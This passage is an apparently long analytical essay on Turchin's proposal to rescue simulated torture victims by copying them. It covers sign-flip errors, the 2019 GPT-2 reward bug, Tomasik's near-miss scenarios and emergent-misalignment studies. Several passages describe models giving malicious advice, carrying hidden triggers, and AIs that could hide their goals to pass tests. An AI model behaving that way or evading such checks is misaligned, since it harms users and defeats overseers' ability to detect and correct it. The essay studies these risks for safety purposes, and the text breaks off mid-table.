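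Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, raised almost the same case in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He asked whether someone who is going to be tortured in an hour should spend that hour making as many copies of themselves as possible, none of whom would be tortured. He had tried for years to find a theory of such expectations and had given up. He suspected that evolution gave us the habit of expecting a personal future, and that this habit will mislead us once minds can copy and merge. But he admitted that many of our wishes are about what we will experience, and he saw no obvious way to restate them as wishes about overall outcomes.

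Yudkowsky was not satisfied, because if he jumped off a cliff and decided not to care about hitting the ground, he would still hit it. It seems to him that some rule governs what he sees next, whatever he cares about. But only one person hits the ground, so the example can't show what the rule would be for someone with 1,001 successors, or that such a rule exists. Twelve years after the original post, Dai wrote that he knew of no significant progress.

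### The 10 to 50 per cent estimate

Turchin estimates that the method has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working. He bases this on what he calls meta-level uncertainty, meaning doubt about which philosophical ideas are valid, rather than on a calculation. He argues that such odds would be good enough for someone in agony, since many cancer treatments succeed less often.

Doctors learn how often a cancer treatment succeeds by following patients. Nobody could measure the rescue's success rate this way, because the woman still with the captor would always report that it had failed, and the copies would report that it had worked even if they were only new people with her memories.

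The estimate also looks high because the scheme requires simulated minds to be conscious and Turchin's five other premises to be true. If these six conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 68% for all six to have a 10% chance of holding, and about 89% for a 50% chance. They are not fully independent, so the real requirement could be somewhat lower.

Someone unsure whether to count copies or branch weights can give each rule some credence and average the resulting chances of relief. It is harder to include the possibility that there is no fact about which successor the captive will become, because the chance of relief would then be undefined rather than zero.

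## Whether the rescue would itself add suffering

In the 2018 version of Turchin's scheme, which copied the captive's agony itself 1,000 times, the benevolent AI would have caused far more pain than the captor. If the captor tortured a woman for a day, the benevolent AI would have added at least 1,000 days of agony, or about 2.7 years. Turchin pointed out the increase himself in *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, and commenters objected strongly. One suggested that something has probably gone terribly wrong if a plan to prevent s-risks involves simulating huge numbers of people in intense pain. Another saw no difference between the plan and torturing people at random.

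The rescuers would also have to do this for every possible victim, because they can't tell who is suffering. If they made 1,000 copies for every one made by a hostile superintelligence, they would produce 99.9% of the agony in the multiverse.

Turchin's first defence was that a tenth of a second of intense pain is bearable because it passes so quickly. A commenter replied that people may cope better with an injury when they expect the pain to end soon, but the copies can't have that expectation. The captive believes her pain will go on, and anyone who believed otherwise would not be an exact copy of her. A tenth of a second also might not feel short. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* notes that digital people might experience time very differently from us. To someone running a million times faster than a brain, a tenth of a second could feel like more than a day.

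Another critic restated the plan without computers. A man who never wanted children decides to have some, abuse them while they are small, and then stop. He reasons that in an infinite universe other parents are already abusing children just like these and are unlikely to stop. Because he will stop, an abused child can hope to be one of his and so hope that the abuse will end. Nobody should accept this excuse. Yet if Turchin is right about identity and probability, the man is right about what abused children should expect, so his mistake must lie elsewhere, in hurting his own children to improve the prospects of others.

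Turchin compared his revised scheme, which copies only the painless next moment, to having healthy children and telling them they used to have very bad lives but are now cured. He conceded that lying to children might seem wrong, and suggested treating the story like a scary film or a bad dream.

The revision adds no agony if the pain stops at once, which Turchin expects for pain of ordinary human strength. But he wants stronger pain to fade gradually, so some of the copies would begin their lives in pain. Suppose each begins with a tenth of the captive's pain. If pain adds up across people, 1,000 copies would together suffer 100 times as much as she does at that moment. Their combined pain would be less than hers only if each began with less than a thousandth of it. The revision therefore works worst for the victims Turchin fears for most, those whose captor has raised their pain beyond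 human limits.

### Remembering torture that may not have happened

Each copy would remember an agony that perhaps nobody in her universe ever felt. Turchin assumes that every possible person exists somewhere, so each memory matches something that happened to someone. If he is wrong, the AI would create enormous numbers of people who remember torture that never happened.

Studies of intensive care patients provide some evidence of the harm such memories do. Of the 157 patients in Wade, Brewin and Weinman's *Intrusive memories of hallucinations and delusions after intensive care*, 65% had hallucinations and 47% had intrusive memories of intensive care before they went home. More than half of those memories included hallucinations. Doig and Solverson's *Wanting to Forget* (2020) describes a man treated for severe pneumonia who remembered a witch mixing potions to poison him and a man in white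 who made him short of breath. The witch was a nurse preparing his medicines, and the man in white was a therapist who had to disconnect him from the ventilator to clear his airway. Learning this relieved some of his anxiety, but for years afterwards he had vivid dreams of being trapped in a cave.

This patient really had been dangerously ill and struggling to breathe, so his memories were not entirely false. McNally (2012), in *Explaining "Memories" of Space Alien Abduction and Past Lives*, describes a clearer case, an experiment with ten people who sincerely reported that aliens had abducted them. Researchers measured their heart rate, sweating and facial tension while they listened to 30-second recordings about their most terrifying encounters. They reacted at least as strongly as Vietnam veterans with chronic post-traumatic stress disorder had reacted to accounts of their own combat,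 yet as a group they were neither depressed nor anxious.

A false memory of terror can therefore cause real fear without ruining a life. But the sample was only ten volunteers, and the result may not hold for someone who remembers centuries of pain designed by a superintelligence.

Telling people the truth can help. Doig and Solverson cite a trial in which 5% of patients who received a diary of their stay, with descriptions and photographs of what had really happened, developed new post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 12% of the others. But a doctor can honestly tell a patient that nobody was trying to kill him, whereas the AI could not be sure of anything so reassuring. On Turchin's theory, the copy is a continuation of someone who was tortured, but on most other theories the torture happened to somebody else, if it happened at all. If the AI simply told the copy she had been saved,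 it would be presenting a disputed theory as fact.

The AI couldn't leave the memory out either, because on Turchin's theory the memory makes her the captive's successor. It could soften the memory soon afterwards, as he proposes, and tell her what it does and doesn't know. The false memory would still harm her, but the harm would probably be small compared with the long and happy life he wants her to have.

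### Whether the same pain can happen twice

The objection to the 2018 version assumes that 1,000 identical agonies are worse than one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends this assumption, which he calls *Duplication*. He argues that if two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there are two experiences. The opposite view, *Unification*, is that there is only one experience, with two physical bases. Bostrom leaves aside whether there would be one person or two.

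Bostrom's first argument against Unification is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would do no harm if an identical brain elsewhere was already in the same state. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure, a conclusion Bostrom thinks we should reject.

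His second argument is that if identical experiences counted only once, observations would be very weak evidence about the world. In an infinite universe, some astronomers will correctly measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a few will wrongly get 3.1. Our own reading of 2.7 is good evidence because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of reading either 2.7 or 3.1 occurs once, however often astronomers get that result.

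Unification would also make your own experience depend on distant strangers. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later. The only defender Bostrom found was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagines surgeons exchanging two identical brains on an operating table, one small part at a time. No single step moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there were two experiences throughout, whatever we say about which brain ended up where.

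| What someone does | If Duplication is true | If Unification is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A captor runs one agony on 1,000 computers | 1,000 times the pain | No more pain than on one |
| A rescuer copies the agony 1,000 times, as in 2018 | 1,000 more agonies | No added pain |
| A rescuer runs 1,000 identical moments of relief | 1,000 moments of relief | One moment of relief |
| Anyone creates an experience that already exists elsewhere | It adds to the total | It adds nothing |

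Unification would excuse the 2018 version, but it would also make the rescue pointless. In Turchin's multiverse every possible experience already exists, so the last row would apply to everything captors and rescuers do. Turchin therefore needs Duplication, which also makes the original objection so strong. He adds that some unease would remain even if exact copies counted morally as one. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively agree that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one.

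It is not obvious when duplicating a computer that runs a mind turns one experience into two. Bostrom imagines splitting all of the computer's wires lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves. He argues that the second experience begins when each half could run on its own if given different inputs. On this view, a captor who doubled every component for reliability but rejoined the signals after each step would add no pain, while one who ran two separate computers would double it. Bostrom thinks some intermediate cases, such as when the insulation leaks, could involve a fractional number of experiences.

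### Minds that come out wrong

Even if every correct copy were free of pain, the random mind generator would also produce damaged people, and they would far outnumber the correct copies. If a mind is a file of 10^15 bits, one file is exactly right, 10^15 files have one wrong bit, and about 5 × 10^29 have two. Many of these errors would be harmless, but Turchin concludes that a simple random generator would most probably make any given person suffer, and describes this as an s-risk for everyone. The generator would also produce nonhuman minds, which might suffer because they were unsuited to the world they woke up in.

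His remedy is to start from a general model of the human mind, which would work only if the model were extraordinarily reliable. Suppose rescuers make a million minds for every one that captors make. If one in a million of the rescuers' minds had a defect that left it in constant pain, the rescuers would create as many sufferers as the captors. If one in 1,000 had the defect, the rescuers would create 1,000 times as many.

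The AI could not safely find these defects by trial and error, because the harm comes from running a faulty mind. It might keep the pain short by running each mind for an instant and pausing any that seemed to be in distress, but it would then have to decide what to do with the paused minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. If so, a damaged version of John Smith would matter no less for being a failed attempt at someone else. They also think we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created, since its maker could have designed it to approve.

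### Replaying the pain of history

Turchin's other remedy, simulating whole lives, would also recreate their suffering. MakoYass, whose objection prompted it, had also warned that most human lives were pretty miserable. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimates the computation needed to simulate human history by assuming 100 billion people who live for 50 years each. A faithful replay would repeat every famine, plague and bereavement in those five trillion years of life. If thousands of AIs did this in different universes, they would create thousands of times the human suffering in history, which is about the scale that defines an s-risk.

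This would be mind crime, and it could be hard to detect. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an AI could create and abuse conscious minds entirely within its own thoughts, so protecting those minds might require monitoring its thoughts.

The AI would also be responsible for suffering that was originally nobody's fault. Crummett, in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, discusses the idea that if our world is a simulation, apparently natural evils are wrongs committed by its makers. An AI that simulated the Black Death would be choosing to cause a plague that originally happened without anyone's choice. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, compares the makers of simulated beings with parents and notes that they have more control over what they create. Their responsibility depends largely on how well they can predict and correct events. Turchin's AI knows how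 history turned out and steers the simulation toward it, so it would foresee the suffering.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom considered whether advanced civilizations might ban such simulations because of the suffering they contain. He replied that it isn't clearly wrong to create a human race, since we tend to think our own existence has great value. That is a reasonable defence of creating people whose lives include some pain, but a weaker defence of repeating a particular plague when the AI could create people without one.

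Turchin proposes to turn off experience whenever pain exceeds a threshold, estimate how the pain would have changed the person, and continue from there. He recognizes that the more accurately an AI can predict a mind without running it, the less it needs the simulation, but that unless it can predict everything, making an exact copy of a person requires someone to live through all of that person's pain again. He doubts that everyone would accept this, even in exchange for immortality in something like paradise.

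His example is a man who lies awake all night with a toothache and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. No historical record shows what he decided.

| How the AI handles the night | Pain in the simulation | Accuracy of the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulates it in full | All of it | As good as the rest of the simulation |
| Turns off experience and estimates the effects | None, if the estimate needs no conscious model | As good as the estimate |
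| Chooses his decision by quantum chance | None | Right in some universes and wrong in others |

Turchin favours quantum chance where it helps, because other universes will contain the men who decided differently. The man would still need to remember the night, so the AI would have to invent a memory of pain that nobody in the simulation felt. Bostrom mentions the same technique in his 2003 paper as a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil. If simulators skip painful experiences and supply false memories of them, perhaps nobody has ever suffered. He adds that you can take this idea seriously only when you are not suffering.

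In the second row of the table, the AI estimates how being badly burned would change someone, which might require a model of that person so detailed that the model itself felt the burns. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar problem with digital actors. An actor may be content while playing a character in pain, but if it prepares by imagining the character in great detail, it might create a second mind that really suffers.

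### The threshold of unbearable pain

Turchin sets the threshold for rescuing captives at pain so intense, long and seemingly endless that a person could rationally prefer death. He uses the same threshold to decide which parts of history the AI should skip. One night of toothache falls below it and counts as normal, while burning alive is above it.

Skipping only moments of pain above a high threshold has the practical advantage of leaving most reconstructed minds unchanged, because most people never experience such pain. But for the same reason, it would prevent little of the suffering in history. The simulation would still include most hunger, grief, slavery and chronic illness, and a benevolent AI would need a much better reason to repeat them than that they are normal.

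The threshold is also a poor guide to who needs rescuing. It depends partly on how long the victim expects the pain to last, so a captor could keep her below it by erasing her memory every hour. The rescuers might then classify her suffering as bearable, even if she had been in pain for centuries without knowing it. They would do better to count how long the pain had actually lasted, though if only separate moments matter, the centuries would not count as one long ordeal.

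### How different moral views judge the rescue

A classical utilitarian would approve of the copying if the copies' happy lives outweighed the damaged minds and the replayed pain, but might prefer to create happy people with no connection to the captive. One commenter argued that if these lives are so good because of relief, the AI could make anyone believe they had just been saved.

The copies are happy people too, so rescue reduces the number of happy lives only through the extra computing needed to search through possible victims, simulate their histories and help them recover. If producing a rescued person took ten times as much computing as producing a new happy person, each rescue would mean nine fewer happy lives. A classical utilitarian would then choose the new people unless the rescue had other benefits, such as discouraging captors.

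Turchin replies that we don't reason this way about the sick. It would be cheaper to pay surrogate mothers to have healthy babies than to care for terminally ill patients, but society still cares for them. People have bonds with particular parents, spouses and friends, and no newcomer can replace them. He adds that one resurrected person would be lonely without her own parents and friends, who would miss theirs in turn, so the AI should eventually resurrect everyone. These bonds are a good reason to want a particular person back. But a doctor treats a patient who is certainly there to benefit, whereas Turchin's critics dispute whether copying benefits the captive.

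Sotala and Gloor describe several views that give suffering more weight than happiness. On one, no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so every damaged mind in agony would count against the rescue, and the happy copies could not offset it. On another, which they trace to Epicureans and Buddhists, happiness is only the absence of suffering, so creating a contented person has no value in itself. Supporters of either view could favour the copying only if it deterred some captors from torture. Prioritarians, who think it matters most to help those who are worst off, would put the captive ahead of almost everyone, but the copying doesn't end her pain in the captor's computer.

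A rights-based view gives the AI a strong reason to help her. Sotala and Gloor suggest that enormous suffering with no means of escape could violate a right to meaningful autonomy. But the people in a replayed plague have rights too, and the rescuer would be violating them. Many defenders of rights would not allow it to torture one person to save another. They would object less to painless copies made without damaged minds or replayed agony, although bringing people back without their consent would still be a problem.

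Turchin's best moral case comes from the view that we should help existing people rather than create happy new ones, so that helping a million people in pain is more important than creating ten million happy people. If the copies continue the captive's life, the rescue helps someone who already exists and is in desperate need. If they don't, the rescue only creates new people, which counts for little or nothing however happy they are, while every damaged mind still counts against the rescue. Someone who holds this view but doubts that a copy in another universe would be the captive should prefer to spend the computing power on people whose suffering it could end.

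## How a small error could turn a protective AI into a tormenting one

Turchin expects hostile AIs to be rare because he thinks they come from unlikely mistakes, such as a minus sign where a benevolent AI's goals should have a plus. If he is right about the cause, the AIs most at risk of becoming tormentors are those built to prevent torment, because reversing their goal would make them pursue it. The same mistake in an AI that cared only about paperclips would only make it avoid paperclips.

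### One character apart

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) defines *hyperexistential risk* as an AI outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe being filled with paperclips. He wants designers to keep an AI's design far from any that would produce such an outcome. Even designs that behave in opposite ways are close in this sense if a small change would turn one into the other.

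Suppose engineers could write down everything people value as a function V that scores every possible future. An AI that maximized V would bring about the best future it could reach, but adding one character to its program, a minus sign, would make it maximize −V and bring about the worst. Having V would also expose the AI to threats, since an extortionist could gain most by threatening to bring about the future with the lowest score.

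Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy, W, which gives something harmless the worst possible score. His example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. The scores below are invented to show how the decoy is supposed to work.

| Future | V | −V | V + W | −(V + W) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People flourish | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Everyone is dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone is in agony | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
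| Everyone is dead and the paper is everywhere | 0 | 0 | −10,000 | 10,000 |

Each AI chooses the future with the highest score in its own column. Without the decoy, reversing the sign changes the choice from flourishing to agony. If the decoy is included, the reversed AI instead chooses a universe covered in paper, which is no worse than one full of paperclips.

The decoy fails because the AI would want to remove it from its goals. Anyone who covered the universe with this paper would do so only because, under the AI's goals, that is the worst outcome. The AI could therefore protect itself by leaving W out of the next version of itself. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to surrogate goals such as Baumann's platinum sphere.

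His fix for the patch is to choose a decoy that would happen at least once anyway, such as a pebble of one exact shape that occasionally forms in nature. Deleting W would not stop these pebbles from forming, so the AI would have some reason to keep W and prevent them. Suppose the AI scores a universe full of pebbles at −10,000, which is 9,000 points worse than universal agony. Deleting W would avoid that 9,000-point difference whenever the sign was reversed. If the chance of a reversal was one in a million, the AI would keep W only if ordinary pebbles lowered its score by more than 0.009 points. That reduction would also have to be far smaller than the 100 points it gets from human flourishing, or it would neglect people to hunt for pebbles. A suitable weight may exist, but an AI that had to choose between a universe full of pebbles and universal agony would choose the agony.

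An idea attributed to Stuart Armstrong is to give the AI a goal that still works if an error flips its sign. Suppose U scores futures from 0 to 1 and X is a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximizes X × U will set X to 1 and make U as high as it can. If an error makes it minimize X × U, it will set X to −1 and still make U as high as it can. This protects against an error that reverses the whole goal, but not against a smaller error inside U. If U rewards happiness and penalizes suffering, and an error turns the penalty into a reward, the AI will produce as much of both as possible.

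### Leaving out the worst fates

Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a full description of human values. He would instead build one that carries out limited tasks and avoids every effect its operators have not approved. Such an AI would avoid torturing people because nobody had approved it, without needing to know that torture is worse than death. If an error reversed its goals, they would not direct it to torture people.

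When people label example outcomes to train an AI, they could apply the same rule by giving death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Yudkowsky also concludes that designers should not ask an early AI to learn human values in general, because anything with enough information to work out those values can also work out which outcome they rate worst.

He does not think designers can keep an AI's design far from ones that would cause ordinary extinction. An AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that could destroy it, so the best they can do is prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. People treat calculators the same way, since a small change could make one answer −34 when asked for 17 + 17. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people rather than keep them alive in pain.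 Designers can therefore hope to stay far from all of those designs.

A reader commenting on another copy of the article, Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, pointed out problems with leaving out the worst fates. If the AI had to choose between everyone's death and everyone's torture, it would not care which happened. It would also refuse to let a severely ill person die, however much they begged. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because values come from comparisons. For example, to learn that someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. Yudkowsky's single label partly answers this second objection, because it hides only the comparisons among the very worst outcomes, but it doesn't help the ill person who wants to die.

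A further problem is that today's language models learn what people dread, whatever goals their designers give them, because they are trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Developers can still control which outcomes get the worst scores in training. An accident at OpenAI shows why this might matter.

### The sign error of 2019

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt to train a language model on human judgments. GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, wrote four continuations of a passage from a book, and people chose the best one. In one version of the task, they favoured positive and happy text. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a reward program that predicted what people would like.

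The researchers then trained GPT-2 to maximize

r − β × KL,

where r is the predicted human approval, KL measures how far the model has drifted from the way it originally wrote, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, the model could earn a high reward with gibberish that happened to please the reward program.

During a routine rewrite of the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the whole reward formula and also the sign of the KL penalty within it. The penalty was therefore reversed twice, and the model in effect maximized −r − β × KL. With only the first reversal, it would have maximized −r + β × KL, which rewards drifting into nonsense. Instead, it kept writing natural English while learning to produce whatever people would like least. The instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote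 nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

The accident closely matches Yudkowsky's worry on a tiny scale. One bug reversed the goal without reducing the model's skill, and the instructions about what to avoid determined what the reversed model produced. If people had rated explicit text no lower than gloomy text, the reversed training would not have favored explicit text. But the model produced only offensive text, and a 2019 language model could not resist being switched off.

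In 2022, researchers at a company that made drug-discovery software deliberately reversed its goal to see how well it could design poisons. Within six hours it had proposed one of the most potent chemical weapons known, along with many molecules that it predicted would be deadlier. The software's ability to predict which molecules harm people was useful for designing both drugs and poisons.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

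Brian Tomasik uses the term *near miss* for an attempt at alignment that narrowly fails. He gives two deliberately simplified examples on his website, Reducing Suffering.

In *SignFlip*, a stray cosmic ray reverses the sign of an AI's perfect description of human values, and the AI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. Error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays, so Tomasik is slightly more worried about human mistakes. He suggests having separate teams write the goals independently. He also gives an everyday example of a reversed meaning causing harm where pure gibberish would have caused none. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a hackers' email "legitimate" when, by his own account, he had meant to type "illegitimate", and the hackers got into the chairman's account.

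In *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The creatures it builds have slightly abnormal brains and live with severe depression, anxiety or other mental illness. Their suffering is much less concentrated than in *SignFlip* because the AI isn't trying to cause it. This kind of error also seems more plausible, since it requires only an imperfect understanding of something complicated. An AI that ran a faulty random mind generator would make the same mistake.

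Giving an AI better values can make the outcome worse if something goes slightly wrong. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that a superintelligence should follow what all sentient beings, including animals and digital minds, would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Moret thinks this would greatly reduce the risk of astronomical suffering if it worked. But an AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to notice that the stranger ones were suffering. If an error reversed the sign of its goal, it would seek the opposite of what every sentient being wants. Moret therefore leaves open whether anyone should try this approach.

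Tomasik calculates when teaching an AI to care about suffering could backfire. Suppose that without this teaching, the future would contain a millionth of the suffering an AI could create. Teaching the AI to prevent suffering could remove at most that millionth. But if an error reversed this goal, the AI would create as much suffering as it could. On average, the teaching would therefore do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal were greater than one in a million.

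This calculation counts only suffering and assumes that a reversed AI could do the maximum damage before anyone stopped it. The figure of a millionth is a guess. Tomasik does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall, although he is less sure whether designers should write it explicitly into an AI's goals.

### How the danger might change as alignment improves

Tomasik hypothesizes that near-miss risk first rises and then falls as people get better at alignment. With no alignment work, the AI pursues something like paperclips, and there is no description of human values to get wrong. Nothing goes wrong with perfect alignment either, so the risk must be highest somewhere in between.

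Nobody knows where the peak is, and its position determines whether further progress makes near misses more or less dangerous. Let c stand for how close an AI is to perfect alignment, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the chance of a serious remaining error is 1 − c, and that the suffering such an error would cause grows as c^k. The expected suffering is then

c^k × (1 − c).

This formula and the values of k in the table are invented. A larger k means that an error is dangerous only if the AI's picture of human values is already very accurate.

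| Closeness to alignment (c) | Expected suffering if k = 1 | Expected suffering if k = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.039 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected suffering by almost two-thirds in the middle column but multiplies it by about 40 in the last. Developers who were halfway to alignment and did not know k could not tell which would happen. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 helps in both columns.

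The hypothesis covers only suffering from near misses, and Tomasik doubts that near misses are the worst case overall. An AI like the one in MisconfiguredMinds might understand people well enough to avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate people in unbearable pain if this were useful. The possibility of a near miss is therefore a weak argument against alignment research in general, but a better one for working specifically on preventing reversals, which Tomasik recommends.

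### When narrow training produces broad malice

Small changes other than a wrong sign can also turn a helpful AI against people. Some language models turned malicious after learning to write insecure code, an effect researchers named *emergent misalignment* in 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments and later results in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered, without explanation, with code that contained a security flaw. In tests, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

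They also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. But the researchers chose those eight questions to show the effect. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was only 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

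The effect disappeared when users asked for the flawed code, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code caused it. Betley and colleagues also found no effect after training on secure code, or after training a model to obey harmful requests. They did produce the effect by training on number sequences from a model that had been told to be evil. These sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911.

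Later work suggests that the training brings out a character the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examined a 14-billion-parameter model and traced the broad misalignment to patterns of internal activity that existed before the harmful training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites similar work by Wang and colleagues, who found "misaligned persona" features whose activity predicts the effect and can switch it on or off. Yudkowsky's advice to leave the worst things out of an AI seems hard to follow if a model learns to imitate malicious people along with everyone else.

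A misaligned model may also keep much of what it knew about behaving well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that had corresponded to honesty before this training. This lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, so the direction still partly worked.

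None of this amounts to SignFlip. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and their models gave acceptable answers most of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models after training on 13 datasets. Its 3,202 test items covered eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. A clean reversal of human values should make a model worse in every respect, so the misbehaviour looks more like a collection of bad habits than the pursuit of −V.

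The effect may get stronger as models improve. Betley and colleagues found almost none of it in weaker models, but about 50% misaligned answers from GPT-4.1, the most recent model they mention. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 openly available models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Extending this trend to a superintelligence would be a guess. It might understand its designers' intentions so well that a few thousand bad examples would not change its character, or it might draw even broader conclusions from those examples.

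The experiments also differ from ordinary training, in which developers mix many kinds of data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone does not realistically represent the full training process. But it also cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models learn a broad change of character more easily than a narrow one. The experiments are good evidence that a small amount of training can have large, unwelcome effects, but they give little indication of how often this will happen by accident.

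### Whether anyone would notice

A completely reversed AI should be easy to spot, which is the strongest reason for calm. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online debate about the OpenAI accident, one participant argued that a tormenting AI would have to be nearly perfect except for one bit. An AI with a reversed sign and a poor description of human values would probably just use people as raw material. Designers also already know about sign errors and are more likely to miss subtler mistakes.

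Another participant considered an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the reverse of the intended goal. They put the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed at less than one in a million. In their experience, such bugs usually stop a program from learning anything. A third participant lowered their estimate of a catastrophe from about one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000 after hearing the arguments, but was still worried. Another put the chance at about one in a million but thought that was high enough to deserve much more attention, since such a bug had already happened once at a major AI company.

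The estimate of less than one in a million depends on how people build the AI. Its author admitted that a sign error would be more plausible if engineers gave a goal to an AI that already knew a great deal about the world, but seriously doubted that anyone would build one that way. Today's language models are closer to that design than to an AI that starts with no knowledge, because they learn about the world from text before developers train them to behave in particular ways. GPT-2, for example, could already write when the sign error occurred. Still, developers shape a model's behaviour gradually, so they have many chances to notice it getting worse.

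A partial failure could be much harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested ways to repair a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1%, so it would have passed the usual test. But some misalignment returned, with low probability, when the questions resembled the original coding tasks. The original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, had shown that researchers could train a model to misbehave only when a secret trigger appeared.

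Researchers disagree about whether stopping the training early would prevent the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models master the coding task before they become misaligned, so developers could stop in between. Betley and colleagues, who checked a 32-billion-parameter model every ten training steps, were less hopeful. The model began learning to write flawed code before its answers to other questions got worse, but it was still getting better at writing that code afterwards. Stopping early might therefore sacrifice some of the skill, and it would help only developers who already knew what to look for.

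These results weaken the claim that errors are easy to detect, but they don't overturn it for SignFlip. An AI that tried to hurt people at every opportunity would fail almost any test, unless it could tell it was being tested and hide what it wanted. One participant in the debate replied that an AI needs time to learn to deceive people, and that a reversed AI would give itself away before then. This is a good answer if the sign is wrong from the start of training, but not if the error occurs later, in an AI that already knows how to deceive.

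### What a rescuer has to know

Turchin's rescuer AI has to find every mind that might be in pain bad enough to make death preferable, so it has to represent the boundary between death and fates worse than death. Yudkowsky would prefer to leave that boundary out, but someone who builds the rescuer cannot. The AI also needs to know how each mind suffers, what would relieve it, and how to produce its next moment, which is the same information a captor would need.

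An AI that never attempted the rescue wouldn't need most of this. An assistant that helps with medical research needs to know that pain is bad, but it doesn't need a catalogue of all possible agonies or the means to create minds that could feel them. The rescue scheme therefore makes a reversed sign more dangerous, even if it doesn't make one more likely.

Such an error could also change the ratio of rescuers to captors. If hostile AIs arise only when a rescuer's sign is reversed, Turchin's ratio of a million to one holds only if this happens at most about once in a million times. If it happened once in 30,000 times, one of the estimates from the online debate, and each AI had equal computing power, everyone would spend about 17.5 minutes a year in pain instead of 32 seconds. That estimate was for AI on Earth, not the average across a multiverse, but Turchin offers no better evidence for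 his own figure.

Turchin cites Yudkowsky's warning and says that people should be very careful with anything so close to an s-risk, because a mistake could cause the suffering they meant to prevent. He also mentions a simpler failure, in which a supposedly benevolent AI covers the universe with pictures of smiling faces instead of making anyone happy. He therefore advises against making an AI carry out the rescue before it is superintelligent and its benevolence is proven. By then, it should be able to decide for itself whether the plan is good.

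The 2018 version of his scheme shows why this caution is sensible. It contained no sign error and was meant only to help, yet it would have caused far more agony than the captor did. People could object in time because he published the plan long before anyone could carry it out, but if an AI acted on such a plan immediately, nobody would have that chance.

In his conclusion, however, Turchin says that people should include curing past suffering among the possible future goals of an AI that becomes a permanent world government. This is consistent with his earlier advice if people add the goal only after the AI has proved benevolent. But an AI that is already benevolent and superintelligent could think of the rescue without being told, so making it a goal would add little except another place for an error. Waiting for proof also requires a test that a hostile AI could not pass, but a reversed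 rescuer would know exactly how a benevolent one should behave.

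## How to tell a rescue from a captivity

Before trusting a superintelligence with simulated minds, people would need a way to check that it was benevolent. Its own assurances would not help, because a captor would give the same ones. There is no agreed test, but five conditions look like reasonable candidates.

| Test | The operator passes if |
| --- | --- |
| Welfare | Each mind's life, taken as a whole, is good for that mind |
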